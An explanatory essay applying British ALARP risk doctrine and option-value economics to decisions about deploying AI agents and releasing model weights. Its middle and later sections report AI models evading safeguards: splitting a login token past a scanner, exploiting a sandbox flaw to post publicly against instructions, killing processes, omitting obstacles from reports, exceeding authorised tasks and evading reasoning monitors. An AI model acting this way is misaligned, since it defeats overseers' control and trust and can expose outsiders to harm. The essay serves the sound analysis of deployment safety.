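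British law requires employers to reduce many risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers usually call this ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, notes that the courts have said little about what the phrase means. It relies on *Edwards v. The National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a mine road. The Court of Appeal held that employers must weigh the risk against the measures needed to eliminate it, and that cost counts for less as the risk grows. In practice, an employer may refuse a measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

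Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a $120,000 loss, an expected loss of $1,200 a year. A control that removes the risk for $600 a year is worth buying. One that costs $2,000 a year would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but a company following ALARP would probably still buy it, because $2,000 isn't grossly more than $1,200. The company could refuse one that costs $50,000 a year. The courts have set no fixed ratio, so the company has to judge the cases in between.

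Keeping a risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) is not enough if the risk is above an upper limit, where it is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites with major chemical hazards, traces this limit to a 1992 document on nuclear power stations that divided risks into three regions. Risks in the top region are unacceptable, and those in the bottom region are broadly acceptable. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues explain in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that a risk in the middle region is tolerable only if it is also ALARP.

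HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* gives the usual limits for tolerable risk. The upper limit for a person's chance of death is about 1 in 1,000 a year for a worker and 1 in 10,000 a year for a member of the public. An accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if analysts expect it more often than once in 5,000 years.

An upper limit protects people who bear a risk but get little of the benefit. Without one, large enough savings for the booking company could justify almost any danger to a guest who is hiding from a violent former partner. The British figures are difficult to apply to AI agents because they cover deaths, and nobody has agreed on equivalents for disclosed secrets or lost records. The probabilities are also hard to establish. To show with 95% confidence that an agent seriously harms fewer than 1 in 10,000 guests, the company would need about 30,000 representative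 trials without a failure.

### Why irreversibility carries extra weight

ALARP weighs how large and how likely a harm is. An irreversible decision has a further disadvantage, because the person who makes it can't change it in response to what they learn afterwards. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) analysed this problem for decisions such as developing wild land, and the economist Henry published a similar analysis in the same year. The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the decision is irreversible and there is a chance to learn more.

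Suppose the negotiating agent would save the booking company $5,000 this season. After that, there is a 90% chance that it saves another $10,000, and a 10% chance that owners discover it has misled them and leave, which costs the company $120,000. Other companies already use the same agent, so by next season everyone will know which outcome to expect.

| Decision | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
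| Deploy now, with no way to withdraw | 5 + 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 120 | 2 |
| Wait, then deploy only if the outcome is good | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 | 9 |
| Deploy now, and withdraw before the loss if the outcome is bad | 5 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 | 14 |

Deploying now is worth 2, never deploying is worth 0, and waiting is worth 9. A manager who compared only the first two would deploy now and forgo 7. Deploying now with the ability to withdraw is worth 14, because the company keeps this season's savings and avoids the loss. The company should pay up to 5 for that ability, since it could get 9 by waiting.

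Irreversibility takes away the chance to avoid the possible loss but doesn't change its size, which is 120 in every version. If the company already knew the outcome, waiting would have no extra value.

The 10% is a guess, as such figures usually are for agents. If the chance of the bad outcome is p, deploying irrevocably is worth 15 − 130p and waiting is worth 10 − 10p. Raising p from 10% to 12% reduces the value of deploying from 2 to −0.6 but the value of waiting only from 9 to 8.8, so waiting is much less sensitive to a wrong guess. Deploying now is the better choice only if p is below about 4%, where the 5 saved this season exceeds the expected loss of 120p.

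Relying on an expected value of 2 also means assuming that the company can survive the bad outcome. If it has only 80 in reserve, it closes in one case out of ten, despite the positive average. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) proposes separate principles for irreversibility and catastrophe. Regulators who don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. When a catastrophe is possible, they should take special precautions against the worst case, partly because people tend not to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses.

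### When waiting is the wrong choice

The company may learn nothing by waiting. Arrow and Fisher assumed that information about the consequences would arrive over time whether or not anyone developed the land. *Quasi-Option Value* (Hanemann, 1985) calls this "independent learning". The assumption fits the example only because other companies are using the agent. If no one else were using it, a company that waited would face the same gamble next season, without this season's 5. That gamble is worth 9 − 12 = −3, so the company would turn it down. Waiting would then be worth 0, less than the 2 from deploying now.

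If the chance of learning the outcome during the wait is q, waiting is worth 9q, which exceeds 2 when q is above about 22%. That threshold is fairly low, but a company that wants to wait should be able to say what it expects to learn and who will find it out.

Delay can also cause irreversible losses. If a hospital postpones software that spots dangerous combinations of medicines, a patient could die from one in the meantime. Sunstein acknowledges that sometimes every option carries a risk of irreversible harm. He adds in *Paralyzing Principle* that trying to take precautions against everything would forbid every step, "including no step at all". Money spent on safety may be impossible to recover too. The OECD gives the example of equipment that has only one use.

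This objection is strong when people would suffer serious harm while waiting for a system, as in the hospital. It is weaker for the booking company, because the calculation already includes the 5 in savings lost by delaying a season. Deploying now would be better than waiting only if the delay caused other permanent losses of more than 7.

### Deploying in stages

A small deployment can provide information that waiting can't. Suppose the booking company tries the agent with a tenth of the owners. The trial brings a tenth of this season's savings, risks a tenth of the loss and reveals the outcome before the company decides about the rest. If the outcome is good, the company earns the full 10 next season. The trial is worth

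0.5 + 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 12 = 8.3

This is nearly as much as waiting for other companies' results, and it works even if there are no other companies to learn from.

The calculation assumes that a smaller trial means a smaller loss. If the owners all talk to one another and a bad outcome in the trial would drive every one of them away, the possible loss is still 120 and the trial is worth −2.5. An agent that can read the whole guest list creates the same problem, because it can disclose all of it even in a trial with ten owners. Early stages therefore have to limit what the agent can reach as well as how many people use it.

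Withdrawal also has to come in time. If r is the probability that the company notices the problem before the loss, full deployment now is worth 2 + 12r. That exceeds the 9 from waiting only if r is above about 58%. For an agent that can delete a database in nine seconds, r may be close to zero.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a staged deployment that caught problems early. A few employees used a model built to work alone for very long periods, and it did things that the company's tests had missed. In one case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login token, so the model split the token into two pieces and reassembled it later. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures and added a monitor that reviews a whole session and can pause it. The company then restored limited access.

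When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. One miss was a command to kill every process the model was allowed to stop on its machine, which did no damage partly by luck, because it timed out before it could run.

The same model also did something that a pause couldn't undo. During an internal evaluation based on a public contest for training a small language model in as few steps as possible, OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack. The contest's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. After an hour, the model found a flaw in its sandbox and used it to post the results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but several contestants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. This did little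 harm, but if the model had posted a secret, stopping it afterward wouldn't have made the information secret again.

According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before outsiders get access. During research, the company relies heavily on isolation. As a model gains access to real systems, OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment, meaning its trained tendency to act as people intend, and on controls in the surrounding software. The later stages therefore depend more on probabilistic safeguards, just as more people are exposed to the model. OpenAI has also built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but the PocketOS deletion took only about a quarter of that time.

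### Releasing a model's weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) treats publishing the weights and offering access through an API as different types of deployment. A developer that offers only an API can add a classifier, ban a user or shut the model down. Once a developer has published the weights, it can't delete the copies that other people have made, even if it takes down its own download page. Publishing the weights is therefore irreversible, whether or not it leads to harm.

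The case against publishing rests on this loss of control. Users can train a model further to remove its safeguards and then run it where nobody monitors it. If researchers discover a dangerous ability a year later, every copy still has it. A developer can't take back published weights but can still publish them later if it waits, so waiting has option value if the developer expects to learn something in the meantime.

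Supporters of publishing model weights can point to the risks of withholding them. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* notes that customers can run open-weight models on their own infrastructure, adapt them to specialised tasks and pay less. A clinic can run such a model on a computer with no outside connection, so its patients' records never reach an AI company. The clinic also keeps the model if the developer withdraws it. Max von Thun, director of Open Markets Institute Europe, told Tom's Hardware that many of the fears about AI safety are genuine, but that large American developers are also commercially vulnerable to cheaper rivals.

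How much harm is prevented by withholding a model's weights depends on what others have already published. Tom's Hardware cites a Mozilla estimate that the best open-weight models are just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. If that is right, withholding a leading model's weights might delay public access to similar abilities by only about four months. That could be long enough for software companies to repair flaws that the model can exploit, but withholding prevents little if an existing open-weight model already matches it. The estimate is general, and the gap may be wider for a particular dangerous ability.

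A developer can offer a model through an API first and publish the weights after several months of use. The developer then has some information before taking the irreversible step, but people who want to misuse the model have a reason to wait until nobody can monitor them. Months without visible misuse on the API are therefore weak evidence about what these people will do with the weights.

### Developers that pause or withhold

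OpenAI's decisions in 2026 show the drawbacks of withholding. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused reinforcement learning on models intended for deployment for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that stricter security had caused significant costs and delays, and that monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. In September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after one of them got past the network restrictions.

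Later that month, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. In some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI planned to train new versions from the same base model, so it would lose time and sales but keep the base model.

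OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later, on 17 November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). The new model had some similar problems. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's account of its tests. The model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most measures of alignment, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. In some tests it was also better at evading software that monitors its written reasoning. OpenAI released it with stronger safeguards and accepted the remaining risk. Jain's published remarks give no numerical threshold, so outsiders can't judge from them how far GPT-6.1 fell short or how comfortably GPT-6.2 passed.

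Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, agrees with the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't make it. A developer profits from having the best model on the market, and its rivals may use any delay to overtake it. The argument is persuasive because much of the harm can fall on outsiders, as it did at Hugging Face. OpenAI gave up a release once, which is some evidence of good faith but weak evidence of what it would do if a delay threatened the company's survival.

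Keeping a model inside the company doesn't remove the risk either. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports* summarises the options employees were debating, which included using future models only internally and no longer training new ones. An Anthropic spokesperson said a model isn't safe just because it stays internal, and the Hugging Face incident supports this. As of 24 November, neither company had announced a general halt to releases, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

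### Safety cases and the law

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

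The Chinese journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how the process would work:

1. The team responsible for the training run writes the safety case.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissent that looks for gaps and gives an independent estimate of the risk, and the training team has to answer it.
3. Senior leaders review the case, including the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.
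4. During training, the run pauses automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert within a set time.

The automatic pause is especially useful because it stops the run even if staff are asleep or undecided. But it depends on the monitor raising an alert, and everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out, so they don't govern the decision to deploy a model. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would count an attempt to misbehave as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. This seems right, since a blocked attempt shows that one fewer safeguard is left to prevent a loss.

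By 1 December, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had proposed shared standards that would require every developer to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models crossed a set level of capability. They left open who would enforce the standards. One measure of capability they suggested is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. If outsiders can't check the threshold, the decision would rest largely with the developers.

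The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring. Before adding a use to the high-risk list, the European Commission must consider eleven factors set out in Article 7, including how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome with the technical means available. Outcomes that damage health, safety or fundamental rights don't count as easily reversible. For example, if an employer's software wrongly rejects an applicant, the harm to her rights doesn't count as easily reversible, even though the employer could still offer her a job.

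Article 7 gives reversibility no fixed weight against the other ten factors, which include the size of the harm and the benefits of the system. It also applies to whole categories of use, so it doesn't settle whether a company should give a particular agent permission to delete a volume or message a stranger.
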